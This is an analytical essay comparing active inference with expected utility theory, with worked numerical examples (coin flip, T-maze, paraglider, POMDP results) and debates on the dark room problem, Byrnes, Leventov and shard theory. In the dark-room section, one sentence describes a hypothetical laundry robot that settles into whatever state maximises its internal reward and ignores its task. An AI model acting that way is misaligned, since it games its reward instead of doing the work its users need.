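Even under these conditions, a standard active inference agent is sure to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. To maximise reward over several steps, a planner can use backward induction, which finds the best last action in every possible state, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. A standard agent instead compares fixed sequences of actions, which is why it stayed at the bottom of the hill in the earlier example. There, food adds 1 to the total and climbing to locate it subtracts about 0.22. An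 agent that climbs and then goes wherever it sees food would get 0.78, against 0.70 for resting and then taking option A. The standard agent still rests, however sharp its preferences are. Da Costa and colleagues prove that an agent using sophisticated inference, the recursive version of the theory, maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

When several actions are equally rewarding, a utility maximiser would be indifferent among them, but the sophisticated agent still has a preference. If it can see the state, it picks the action that leaves its future states most varied, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

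The theorem gives proponents of active inference a good argument. For any utility maximiser in a finite and fully specified problem, they can build a sophisticated active inference agent that makes one of the choices the maximiser would accept. But the construction works by making the agent's information term negligible, so a utility theorist can accept the theorem and still ask what that term explains when preferences are less sharp.

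### A strict preference for a coin flip

A simple case shows that the term can make a real difference. Suppose an agent cares only whether a coin lands heads or tails, can see the result, and has a preference of 0.5/0.5. It can flip a fair coin, place the coin heads up, or place it tails up. Since nothing is hidden, there is no ambiguity, and the score is the expected surprisal under the preference minus the entropy of the forecast:

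flip: 0.693 − 0.693 = 0

heads or tails for certain: 0.693 − 0 = 0.693.

The agent strictly prefers the flip to both certain outcomes. No utility function over heads and tails allows this, because the flip's expected utility is the average of the two utilities, and an average can't be higher than both.

The agent's preferences violate only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, independence. The agent finds heads at least as good as tails. Independence requires this ranking to hold when each option is mixed equally with heads. Mixing heads with heads gives heads for certain, and mixing tails with heads gives a fair coin flip, so the agent should find heads for certain at least as good as the flip. Instead, it prefers the flip. The other three axioms hold because every lottery has a numerical score that changes smoothly with the probabilities.

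A utility theorist could restore the axiom by treating "heads after a flip" and "heads by placement" as different outcomes, just as she can add the situation to the outcome when preferences depend on context. Utility theory then fits the choice to flip, but it would have fit the opposite choice equally well. Active inference predicts the choice to flip from the 0.5/0.5 preference alone.

The size of the effect depends on β. Suppose someone pays the agent to place the coin heads up, and the payment adds r to the reward. The payment raises log preference by βr, so the agent accepts once r exceeds 0.693/β. It therefore gives up to 0.693 units of reward for the flip when β is 1, but less than 0.007 when β is 100. An experimenter who wants to detect a taste for variety has to know how sharp a person's preferences are.

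### The T-maze

Sajid and colleagues tried to show the advantage of active inference with a simulated mouse in a T-shaped maze. The cheese is in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which one. The mouse has two moves, and it can't leave the left or right arm after entering. Its log preference is 6 for finding cheese, −6 for choosing the wrong arm and 0 for anything else. They simulated 50 trials with each of three agents, one minimising expected free energy, one maximising expected utility and one maximising information gain.

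The active inference agent always went to the cue and then to the cheese. The information maximiser went to the cue and then either stayed there or returned to the centre. The utility maximiser was as likely to wait in the centre as to visit the cue, and in the first trial it waited and then entered the wrong arm. Sajid and colleagues explain that this agent places no value on information and is therefore indifferent to the cue.

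Kuhn disputes the explanation. Let the cheese be worth 1 and the wrong arm −1. Gambling on an arm is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0,

while checking the cue and then going to the cheese is worth 1. A utility maximiser prefers the second plan, even though it gives information no value of its own.

The original comparison ruled out the plan "cue, then wherever it points". Sajid and colleagues list the ten policies available to each agent, and all are fixed sequences such as "cue, then left" and "cue, then right". Before each trial, the utility maximiser expected "cue, then left" to find the cheese only half the time, so it valued that sequence at 0, the same as "wait, then left". All ten sequences tie at 0 in expected utility. This tie explains why the simulated agent was indifferent to the cue, but not why it never entered an arm on its first move. Once it happened to visit the cue, it no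 longer hesitated between the arms.

Expected utility theory doesn't restrict an agent to fixed sequences of actions. In Savage's version, an option assigns an outcome to every state of the world, so following the cue is an ordinary option. The simulation therefore compares two ways of scoring fixed sequences, and shows that a bonus for information can make up for a planner's inability to foresee its own reactions. This is useful because contingent plans take more computation, but it isn't evidence that utility maximisers ignore information. Friston and colleagues also use a T-maze in their 2026 paper, and they limit the agent to planning one step ahead so that it can't solve the problem by planning two.

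In 2024, Da Costa and colleagues used a version of the maze in which the mouse can leave a wrong arm, so a wrong first guess loses less reward. In Kuhn's account of the payoffs, a mouse that guesses right collects 2 over the two periods, one that guesses wrong and corrects itself ends with 0, and one that checks the cue first always gets 1. Guessing and checking both average 1, so an agent whose utility is proportional to reward is indifferent between them. Kuhn points out that economists have long described caution with a concave utility function, which rises less with each further unit of reward. If utility is the square root of reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × √2 = 0.707, while checking the cue still has a utility of 1.

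This reply shows that utility theory can produce the choice, but for a different reason. The mouse goes to the cue because that route is safe. If a third route offered a guaranteed reward of 1 but no information, the cautious utility maximiser would be indifferent between that route and the cue, while an active inference agent would still prefer the cue.

### The paraglider

Kuhn also offers a case in which he thinks utility theory does better. A paraglider who prefers to fly from greater heights can try to climb one of two mountains. The attempt on the lower mountain, 1 kilometre high, succeeds with probability 0.6, and the attempt on the taller one, 1.5 kilometres high, succeeds with probability 0.4. A failed attempt ends in a chasm at height 0.

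The expected height is 0.6 kilometres in both cases. If log preference equals height, the active inference agent is indifferent, because the 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 forecasts also have the same entropy, 0.673. A cautious person with a square-root utility prefers the lower mountain, by 0.6 to 0.4 × √1.5 = 0.490. Someone who enjoys risk, with a utility equal to the square of height, prefers the taller mountain, by 0.9 to 0.6. Kuhn concludes that utility theory can describe differences in caution that the active inference agent lacks.

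The difference disappears if the modeller uses the same utility to define the agent's preference. With p*(s) ∝ exp(√height), expected free energy is −1.273 for the lower mountain and −1.163 for the taller one, omitting a shared constant, so the agent now prefers the lower mountain, as the cautious person does. Kuhn acknowledges that the two theories can agree in this way, but he doubts that a theory based on physics can allow each agent its own utility function. Active inference modellers already set utility equal to log preference and vary preferences between agents, so this doubt concerns the philosophy behind the theory more than its models.

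Adding a third option, a safe path to a hill 0.6 kilometres high, makes the example less favourable to active inference. Lower values of G are better.

| Option | Expected height | Expected utility (square root) | G if log preference is height | G if log preference is √height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mountain | 0.6 | 0.600 | −1.273 | −1.273 |
| Taller mountain | 0.6 | 0.490 | −1.273 | −1.163 |
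| Safe hill | 0.6 | 0.775 | −0.600 | −0.775 |

The cautious utility maximiser ranks the hill first and the active inference agent ranks it last, although both have the same square-root utility. The active inference agent also favours varied outcomes, and the hill has only one. Da Costa and colleagues write that minimising the risk term leads to risk-averse decisions, but here the agent prefers a 40 per cent chance of falling into a chasm to a safe walk. If β multiplies all the log preferences, the agent chooses the hill once β exceeds 3.85, so a modeller has to get both the shape and the scale of the preferences right.

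### Utility with limited deliberation

One interpretation of β comes from economics. Information-theoretic bounded rationality describes an agent that has a utility function but can only deliberate so much. The agent starts from a default distribution P over outcomes, and deliberation moves it to a better distribution Q. The theory measures the effort by the divergence between them, so the agent maximises

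E_Q[U] − (1/β) D_KL[Q ‖ P].

Here 1/β is the price of deliberation in units of utility. The best distribution is

Q*(s) ∝ P(s) exp(βU(s)).

For example, suppose the default gives two outcomes equal chances and their utilities are 1 and 0. If deliberation carries no penalty, the agent makes the better outcome certain. If β is 1, the agent raises that outcome's probability to 0.731, and if β is 0, the probability stays at 0.5.

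Kuhn uses this theory to connect active inference to utility theory. He takes Q* as the agent's goal, assumes it doesn't depend on the agent's action, and substitutes it into the formula above. The agent then chooses the action that minimises the divergence between its forecast and its goal. When the agent can see the state, that divergence equals expected free energy. On this reading, an active inference agent's taste for variety comes from the penalty for departing from a default, so a utility theorist doesn't have to treat it as a separate motive.

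The two theories score options differently when some states are hidden. Kuhn finds that the bounded utility maximiser's score is expected free energy minus ambiguity. If the preference is over outcomes, this leaves only the risk term. This can change the agent's choice. In the earlier food example, with a preference of 0.9/0.1, the bounded utility maximiser chooses option A because it has the lower risk. The active inference agent also counts ambiguity and chooses option B.

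The bridge also assumes that Q* does not depend on the action. Formally it does, because the default does, but Kuhn removes this dependence so that the goal can serve as a prior preference. The bridge further assumes that the result of limited deliberation becomes a person's goal, which an economist could reject while accepting that deliberation takes effort. Kuhn presents the bridge as a way to compare the theories rather than a proof that either contains the other, and he grants that expected utility theory has no equivalent of the first principles from which proponents derive active inference.

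### The value of information

Utility theory has its own measure of the value of information. In 1966 Ronald Howard defined it as the difference between the utility a decision-maker can expect with the information and without it, so information that couldn't change the decision is worth nothing. At the hill, the animal has a 0.7 chance of food if it can't see the patches and is certain of food if it can. The view is therefore worth 0.3 on a scale where food is worth 1, and the animal should sacrifice up to that much utility to get it.

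Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, uses this measure to compare active inference with the best possible planning in a POMDP. He treats the agent's belief b as the state of the problem, so that a planner moves from belief to belief. The optimal planner receives the ordinary expected reward and takes into account that each observation will change its belief. A standard active inference agent has a different reward,

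R(b, a) = expected log preference + information gain,

and plans as though its belief would change only through its forecasts, without any observations. On Wei's account, the information term compensates for this omission. It stands in for the benefit of future observations that the agent leaves out of its plan.

The substitute can be too small or too large. At the hill, the agent values the view at 0.693 in units of log preference, or 0.15 on the scale where food is worth 1. That is about half the true value and less than the disutility of the climb. If the hill overlooked patches that the animal could never reach, the true value would be 0, but the agent would still value the view at 0.15.

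Wei derives bounds on how much reward an agent can lose compared with the optimal planner. He compares the active inference agent with one that plans in the same way but has no information term. Both update their beliefs when they actually observe something. In each bound, one part grows with the average information gain. If γ is the discount factor, by which rewards lose value with each step of delay, and R_max is the largest reward, this part is proportional to

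γR_max / (1 − γ)² without the information term, and

γR_max / (1 − γ)² − 1 / (1 − γ) with it.

With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the figures are 90 and 80, so the information term improves the guarantee by about a ninth.

The result doesn't prove that either agent actually loses less than the other, because both figures are upper limits on the loss. Wei also assumes that preferences are strong enough for reward to outweigh curiosity, and that each step brings an information gain of at least 2, which requires distinguishing among more than seven equally likely possibilities. The cue in the T-maze gives a gain of 0.693, so the theorem doesn't cover the example that proponents most often use. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and says that the agents would differ very little in easier problems.

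Wei's analysis also raises a problem for sophisticated inference. A sophisticated agent already takes its future observations into account, so it values information for its usefulness, just as the optimal planner does. The information term then adds to a value that is already correct. Wei shows that the agent's reward is concave in its belief, so an uncertain agent gets more reward than a certain one, other things being equal. A sophisticated agent may therefore gather too much information at the expense of its task. As in the food example, sharper preferences reduce the problem.

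### Expected free energy as a utility for beliefs

A utility theorist can also accept the information term and call it a utility. Researchers in 2010 introduced a version of the POMDP called the ρ-POMDP, in which the agent also gets a reward ρ for the condition of its own beliefs, such as how certain they are. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that a sophisticated active inference agent solves a problem of this kind. The value of making an observation is

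V(observe) = −cost + w × information gain + expected value of the best next action,

and minimising expected free energy gives the same choices as setting the weight w to 1. The proof covers finite problems without discounting in which looking around leaves the hidden state unchanged. A medical scan qualifies but a biopsy doesn't.

When utilities can depend on beliefs, utility theory covers expected free energy exactly in these problems. This makes the theory less specific, because ρ could reward certainty, doubt or anything else, whereas active inference specifies one ρ. Wei mentions a related theorem that any behaviour is optimal for any reward under some choice of prior beliefs, which raises the question of whether behaviour can reveal beliefs and preferences separately.

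Cooper and Velasquez tested whether a weight of 1 on information gain is a good choice. They gave the same planner, looking the same number of steps ahead, either reward alone or reward plus information gain, and used four tasks. In the Tiger problem, an agent listens at two doors to avoid opening the one with a tiger behind it. In the bandit task, it inspects four options before choosing one. In RockSample, it checks rocks from a distance before collecting them. In the inspection task, it must find faulty components.

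| Task | Mean reward, reward alone | Mean reward, with information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5.15 | 5.23 |
| Medical diagnosis | −2.37 | −1.50 |
| Bandit | 5.65 | 6.27 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 |
| RockSample, 11 rocks | 13.64 | 13.64 |
| Inspection, 8 components | −17.85 | −20.60 |
| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 |

The agents tie in the Tiger problem because reward alone is enough reason to listen. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100, so a blind guess is worth −45 on average. Listening once indicates the right door 85 per cent of the time, which raises the value of a guess to −6.5, though listening itself subtracts 1 point. In the inspection of 8 components, the information term raised diagnostic accuracy from 73.0 to 87.9 per cent, but the extra tests lowered total reward. In another task, with two states and mild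 penalties, the agent explored too much and did better when the information term had half the weight.

The large gain with 8 rocks comes from a planner that couldn't look far enough ahead to see the benefit of checking a rock. A planner that maximised reward with unlimited foresight could not earn less reward than one with an added motive. The tests therefore support information gain as a shortcut for planners with limited foresight, rather than as a correction to utility theory.

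Cooper and Velasquez say that the weight of 1 follows from the theory and removes the need for tuning. But they used each task's rewards directly as log preferences, so the scale of the rewards sets the balance between information and reward, as the sharpness of the preference did in the food example. If someone divided every reward in the Tiger problem by 100, a utility maximiser would behave as before, while the active inference agent would give information 100 times as much weight relative to reward.

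### A convex decision problem

Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, identify the mathematical difference between the theories more precisely. They describe a plan by the probability q_t(s, a) that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. In ordinary reward maximisation, the value of a plan is linear in these probabilities. If one plan is worth 4 and another is worth 6, a plan that gives half the weight to each is worth 5. Up to a constant, expected free energy is

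G = Σ_t Σ_s,a ℓ_t(s, a) q_t(s, a) − Σ_t H(states at step t),

where ℓ is a fixed cost based on the preferences. The first part is linear, as in reward maximisation. The entropy part is the only one that isn't, and it makes the whole function convex, or bowl-shaped.

The earlier coin example is the simplest case. If q is the probability of heads, the score is 0.693 at q = 1, 0.368 at q = 0.9 and 0 at q = 0.5, and it rises again as q falls below 0.5. The active inference agent minimizes this score, so it strictly prefers to flip. Expected utility can't produce that strict preference because it is linear in q, so either q = 0 or q = 1 is always at least as good as anything between them.

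A search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function can't get stuck in a higher local minimum, and Milosevic and colleagues use this to find the best plan with methods from reinforcement learning. In each round, their algorithm calculates how likely the current plan is to reach each state. It then rewards each state for being preferred and for being improbable under the current plan, and shifts the plan towards higher reward. If the coin currently lands heads with probability 0.9, the bonus for improbability is −ln 0.1 = 2.303 for tails and only 0.105 for heads, so the plan moves towards tails until the bonuses are equal. No fixed reward function could replace these bonuses, since they change with the plan. After K rounds, the score is above its lowest possible value by an amount at most proportional to 1/K.

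In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares with one preferred corner, a reinforcement learner took the direct route, as such learners typically do, while the active inference agent's planned positions stayed spread across the grid. In a second test with 100 squares, no preferences and some unreliable observations, the active inference agent learned an accurate model of the grid faster than the alternatives. An agent driven by reward alone had no reward to pursue in this test and learned almost nothing.

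The guarantee applies while the agent's model of the world stays fixed. A learning agent changes its model in response to what it observes, and what it observes depends on its plan. Milosevic and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how smoothly the model responds, that some combination of plan and model is stable under this process. They leave open whether a learning agent would reach such a combination, and whether its model would be accurate if it did.

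## The case for keeping beliefs and desires apart

Even where active inference and expected utility theory predict the same choices, critics object to treating a goal as a kind of belief, because a mismatch with the world is a reason to change a belief but not a desire. If the ward manager finds no milk in the fridge, she should stop believing there is some there, but if she wants milk there, she has a reason to go to the shop and no reason to stop wanting it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

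*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) describes a puzzle for predictive processing, a family of theories that includes active inference and holds that the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. On the traditional view, a thirsty person drinks because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. In predictive processing, a single prediction replaces both the desire and the belief. She predicts that she is drinking, and the prediction is false until she drinks. But she could also remove the error by predicting that she won't drink, which may be easier than finding water, so a theory without desires has to explain why she drinks instead.

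### The dark room problem

The best-known version of the puzzle places an agent in a dark, silent and empty room. Almost nothing there is surprising, so an agent that only avoids surprise seems to have no reason to leave. But people find such places unbearable after a while. Hunger alone doesn't explain why they would leave, because it is easy to predict in an empty room. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagined lying there with his eyes shut and correctly predicting that he would get hungrier and then die.

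Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) give the standard reply in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston points out that surprisal depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. The agent minimises H(s | m), its average surprisal under its own model m, rather than H(s), the variety of the sensations s, which a dark room would minimise. An animal that evolved to expect food and light finds an empty dark room very surprising, while some animals have evolved to expect caves and do live in them.

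Suppose the hungry animal assigns food a probability of 0.9, and the room never contains any. Each look around the room has a surprisal of −ln 0.1 = 2.303. In a meadow where food turns up on 70 per cent of visits, the average surprisal is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765, so the animal leaves. But if the animal learns from its time in the room, as a forecaster would, its probability of food might fall to 0.01. Surprisal in the room would then be 0.010, and in the meadow it would average 3.227, so the animal would stay. The standard reply works only if the animal keeps expecting food despite the evidence.

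Thornton doubts that the principle explains much if a theorist can choose the agent's expectations freely. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise and see the same pink blob. The first expects solid objects, so it moves about to sharpen the blob's edges and crashes into a barrier. The second expects blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that evolution would select the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark is not fully satisfied, because one woodland supports many kinds of animal with different expectations.

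Another reply relies on curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent has to minimise prediction error over the long term, so it leaves the room to learn things that will improve its later predictions. They formalise this with expected free energy, which includes a reward for information, but that reward disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn. Sun and Firestone's examples include people who replay a favourite song and a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. Neither activity teaches them much that would improve later predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading or rollercoaster riding in detail.

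Giving an agent a separate reward doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour either. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents that maximise an internal reward. A laundry robot rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes could settle into whatever state brings the most reward and ignore everything else. The dark room problem is therefore evidence that an agent needs suitable goals, but it doesn't by itself show that those goals can't be predictions.

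### Goals as optimistic predictions

Sun and Firestone accept that an agent would leave a dark room if it predicted that it doesn't linger in dark rooms. They doubt that this explains anything, since a theorist could equally explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stand still. They compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcing", used this way, has no explanatory force because it would fit whatever people did.

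The prediction would also have to resist revision, and few predictions about behaviour seem to. If "I drink when I'm thirsty" were fixed, nobody could fast, go on hunger strike or refuse unsafe water. A theorist could add an exception for each case, but with enough exceptions the prediction would merely describe what people do. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) argues that solutions within predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or too hard to compute. Klein thinks the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

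In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answer that precision determines whether a prediction works as a goal or as a belief. An agent acts to make a high-precision prediction true and revises a low-precision one. Some predictions about the body, such as having enough blood sugar, are precise from birth, while others become precise through habit or social learning. In a hunger striker, an ideal temporarily has higher precision than the expectation of being fed. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths but does badly may revise her expectation, which turns something like a goal into something like a belief.

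This account of how goals change with the situation is attractive, but it uses one quantity for both expectations and goals, which can differ. Suppose the child expects a mark of 80 and gets 50. Under the precision rule, her expectation falls to 77 if it has nine times the precision of the result, and to 65 if the precisions are equal. High precision preserves the goal, but it also makes her overconfident about her next mark. Describing a child who realistically expects 50 next time but still badly wants 80 requires one number for her forecast and another for her goal.

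Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, also reply that the word "optimistic" reintroduces desires. Most people would call a prediction of a feast optimistic, but an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation, because they want different things. Sun and Firestone argue that bodily needs alone don't explain this difference. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip and a thermostat keep the body in perfect balance, and they doubt that anyone would stay. Some supporters of the free energy principle also dislike the word. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that people can wish for pessimistic outcomes.

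### One distribution or two

Sun and Firestone's hardest case is an unwelcome prediction. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she brings less cash and asks her friends to watch her. If people act to make their predictions come true, she should drink more instead.

The active inference models of decision avoid this result because they contain two distributions, the forecast q(o | π) and the preference p*(o). Suppose she expects to stay sober with probability 0.2 if she brings plenty of cash and 0.7 if she leaves most of it at home, and her preference gives staying sober 0.9. Without any information gain, expected free energy is minus expected log preference:

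plenty of cash: −(0.2 ln 0.9 + 0.8 ln 0.1) = 1.863

little cash: −(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1) = 0.765.

She leaves the cash at home. If her pessimistic forecast of 0.2 were also her preference, the scores would be 0.500 with plenty of cash and 1.194 with little, so she would bring the cash. The objection therefore holds against a theory with only one kind of prediction, but not against the standard decision model.

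Proponents of active inference describe desire in different ways. Clark, in *Beyond Desire?* (2020), says that one construct plays the role of both belief and desire, and that desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape predictions. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024), develop the idea that some predictions motivate action because they have priority over others. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022), distinguish models of movement, which need no desires, from models of decision, where they equate the prior preference with what a person desires. On their reading, active inference keeps the ordinary distinction between belief and desire, and only the notation is unfamiliar.

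Their reading fits the models best, but it weakens the claim that goals are beliefs. If a preference were an ordinary belief, experience would revise it. Suppose the hungry animal's preference starts with a count of nine for food and one for no food. After 90 days without food, the counts would be 9 and 91, and the animal would prefer no food. To prevent this, a modeller has to exempt the preference from the learning rule that updates the animal's forecasts, so the preference works as a desire even though it is written as a probability distribution.

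### Byrnes on expecting and wanting

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies how the brain works, argues that expecting and wanting need different mechanisms. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he accepts much of the science that active inference draws on. He thinks the cortex, together with the neighbouring thalamus, has a generative model that predicts sensory input and learns from its errors. He also accepts that the cortex interprets sensory input by something like approximate Bayesian inference, and that the model includes the person's own actions. Someone about to stand up, for example, predicts that her head will move. He does not object if the calculations include a term called variational free energy.

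Byrnes rejects the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. He argues that because the principle is mathematical, as its proponents accept, anyone can derive its consequences directly from its premises. He concludes that it is worth learning only if it makes those derivations easier. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities, passes this test because physicists who try to avoid it end up repeating its proof. Byrnes knows of no claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to explain with the free energy principle.

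Byrnes adds that the principle applies to bacteria as well as to people, so it can't imply that an organism learns a model of its surroundings. A simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn. One reader objected that similar arguments would count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a general reformulation of the laws of motion. Byrnes replied that Hamiltonian mechanics passes his test, since anyone who works on practical problems in physics will keep encountering it.

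Byrnes also considers a thermostat, which in the language of active inference "predicts" a constant temperature that the heater then makes true. He asks what would happen if the thermostat were sticky, or if two thermostats both had to switch on before the heater started. Someone who thinks in terms of feedback can answer easily, but he expects that someone who thinks in terms of prediction would struggle. He makes the same point about a lizard that seeks warm places when it feels cold and cool places when it feels hot. One can describe the lizard as learning from a reward that changes with its condition, and he says that calling its constant body temperature a prediction adds only confusion. It also blurs the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which actually calculates what will happen.

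Byrnes argues that learning to predict differs from learning to act. If the manager expects her brother to laugh and he falls silent, she learns what she should have predicted, and her brain can use the full difference to correct its model. If she criticises him and they quarrel, she learns that criticism went badly, but not whether a joke, a letter or silence would have gone better. Learning to predict is therefore supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer, while learning to act is reinforcement learning, which needs some way to explore. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for the two, even though one equation can describe both.

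Byrnes's argument is strongest for skills that an agent learns by trial and error. An active inference agent that plans can train its model on ordinary prediction errors and then use it to forecast the results of actions it hasn't tried, so it doesn't have to be shown the right action each time. To rank those actions, it also needs preferences, which prediction errors don't supply. The argument therefore supports a separate source of value more strongly than it supports a separate algorithm for every action.

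Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, gives speed as a further reason to doubt that prediction error is enough on its own. If someone opens her front door and sees an elephant, her brain has to replace a very wrong model quickly. An error signal that indicates only whether a guess was right takes little capacity, but the brain may need many guesses. A signal that describes the whole difference between the guess and the elephant takes as much capacity as a description of the elephant, so the brain might as well send the description. Klein grants that prediction error works well for some tasks, such as controlling movement, but he thinks each case needs its own evidence.

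### Leventov's reply

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, answers Byrnes point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He defends the principle as a general framework that could help people reason about future AI systems whose design nobody yet knows. He argues that feedback control is a good way to think about systems that engineers design, but an incomplete one for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. He cites the experiment in which cultured neurons learned to play Pong as an example of a useful application of the principle.

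Leventov says that reinforcement learning is no more the normal description of the lizard than active inference is, and that scientists should find out which algorithm predicts the lizard's behaviour better. This is a fair answer to Byrnes, who relies heavily on which description is easier to think with. Leventov also prefers active inference because it yields a form of reinforcement learning as a limiting case, but not the reverse. But a more general theory fits more kinds of behaviour, so its generality is not evidence that the lizard's brain uses it.

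Leventov agrees that brains almost always implement perception and action separately, but argues that theorists should also study the system the two form together. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who says that organisms perceive the world in order to act in it. Seth's claim is true, but it doesn't answer the argument about learning. A utility maximiser also uses its beliefs to choose its actions, and two parts of a system can work closely together while learning from different signals.

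Leventov disagrees with Byrnes most directly when he says that goals are "just beliefs about the future". He thinks this definition clears up much of the confusion about what it means to be an agent. A woman who expects to drink too much but aims not to is a counterexample, unless "belief" has a special sense that excludes her actual forecast. Leventov concedes that the free energy principle doesn't explain where such goals come from. He regards these goals, and the rule that agents minimise expected free energy, as assumptions that the principle inspired but does not imply.

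Leventov's main worry about active inference is how it handles context. The theory assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities, and he doubts that most agents can. Suppose someone answers three yes-or-no questions, two at a time, and always gives opposite answers to the two she hears. No single set of three answers could produce this pattern, because at least two of the three would have to match. A modeller could treat each pair of questions as a separate context, but the same question would then need different answers in different contexts. Leventov expects the final theory to use the mathematics of quantum probability, and he compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which is wrong in general but still useful.

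### Shard theory

Shard theory keeps a separate source of value and makes it depend on context. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed it in 2022 to explain how people acquire values. Like Byrnes, they think that the brain learns about the world largely by prediction, while simple built-in circuits deliver rewards for things such as a sweet taste. Each reward strengthens the computations that led up to it. A toddler who sees a carton of juice, grabs it and tastes sugar becomes more likely to grab juice when she sees it. A shard is a learned influence of this kind, activated by situations like those in which rewards strengthened it. As the toddler's model of the world improves, her juice shard can also favour a plan to fetch juice from the next room.

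Pope and Turner also argue that genes can't specify most values directly. Each brain learns the concept of death for itself and stores it differently, so the genes have no fixed place to attach a fear of it. This is a problem for active inference too, because evolution could build in a preference for a certain blood sugar level, which the body has sensors for, but it could hardly build in a preference for being a respected manager. Critics object that even political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replies that genes could affect attitudes indirectly, through differences in how people learn.

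In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Pope says values have two parts. One is a bias in which plans occur to people. If they think about getting someone's mother out of a burning building, they imagine firefighters, not an explosion that throws her body clear. The other is the ability to compare plans and judge which is better. The bias resembles a habit in active inference, and it can distort forecasts. Pope says that when people imagine an experiment that punishes groups of beetles for breeding too fast, they tend to predict, wrongly, that the beetles will restrain themselves. Shard theory therefore allows values to influence beliefs, but it doesn't reduce comparing plans to prediction.

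### The same history under both theories

Suppose the manager corrects six mistakes in her first weeks on the ward, and a senior doctor praises her each time. In a simple model of reinforcement, her tendency to speak up has a strength w, which starts at 0, and she speaks up with probability exp(w) / (1 + exp(w)). Each reward adds 0.5 to w in the presence of the ward's cues. After six rewards, w is 3 on the ward and the probability is 0.95. At her brother's table, without those cues, the probability is still 0.5. If the conversation turns to a patient's treatment and half the strength carries over, the probability is 0.82.

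In active inference, she learns what to expect. Suppose her preference gives praise 0.9 and criticism 0.1, a gap of 2.197 in log preference, and she knows that silence brings praise half the time. If she starts with one count each for praise and criticism, she now expects a correction on the ward to bring praise with probability 7/8. If we ignore habit and curiosity, speaking up has an advantage over silence of (0.875 − 0.5) × 2.197 = 0.824. With a precision of 4, she speaks up on the ward with probability 0.96. Her counts for home haven't changed, so she still speaks up there with probability 0.5.

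Now a new director announces that spoken corrections will bring criticism nine times out of ten. If the manager believes this, the active inference model predicts that she will speak up with probability 0.03. The simple reinforcement model still predicts 0.95, and she would need six reprimands, each of which subtracts 0.5, to return to 0.5. However, this test doesn't count against shard theory as a whole, because mature shards also use a model of the world to choose between plans. Other tests would be needed to distinguish shard theory from active inference.

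| Test | A shard that values patients' safety | Active inference with a fixed preference for praise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever know whether she corrects mistakes | She keeps protecting patients, by new means if necessary | She stops, unless the habit is strong |
| She repeats an action that brings no reward | The tendency doesn't grow | The tendency grows with each repetition |
| She can pay for a fact that she will never use | She declines, unless past rewards have made her curious | She may accept |

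The most useful test is whether she finds new ways to keep patients safe. A strong habit could make her go on correcting people after the praise stops, but it wouldn't make her invent new methods. If she invents one, she has acquired a new desire. An active inference modeller could allow her preferences to change, and Van de Cruys and colleagues say that people learn their goals by Bayesian inference. The two theories would then differ in what drives the change. In shard theory, reward drives it, whereas an active inference model would need a specific rule for learning preferences before anyone could test the model.

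### A predictive repair for shard theory

Shard theory leaves unclear how reflexes such as grabbing juice combine into an agent that cares about the world beyond its own actions, and why the model of the world should be separate from the shards. One contributor to the online discussion suggests that a predictive account of value could answer both questions. Suppose someone is confident that she will pay next month's rent. Paying it counts in favour of both the beliefs that made her confident and the actions she took in the meantime, and failing to pay counts against both. Because the prediction seldom comes true without effort, this kind of learning favours people who plan ahead. It would also leave their beliefs and values thoroughly mixed, which the contributor accepts. Another critic thinks that most of what is true in shard theory had already appeared, mainly in work on active inference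 and predictive processing.

The repair also strengthens actions that fulfil unwelcome predictions. If the tenant confidently expects to miss the rent and does miss it, the rule strengthens the actions that led to the missed payment. To prevent this, the rule has to favour success over accuracy, which requires a separate measure of success.
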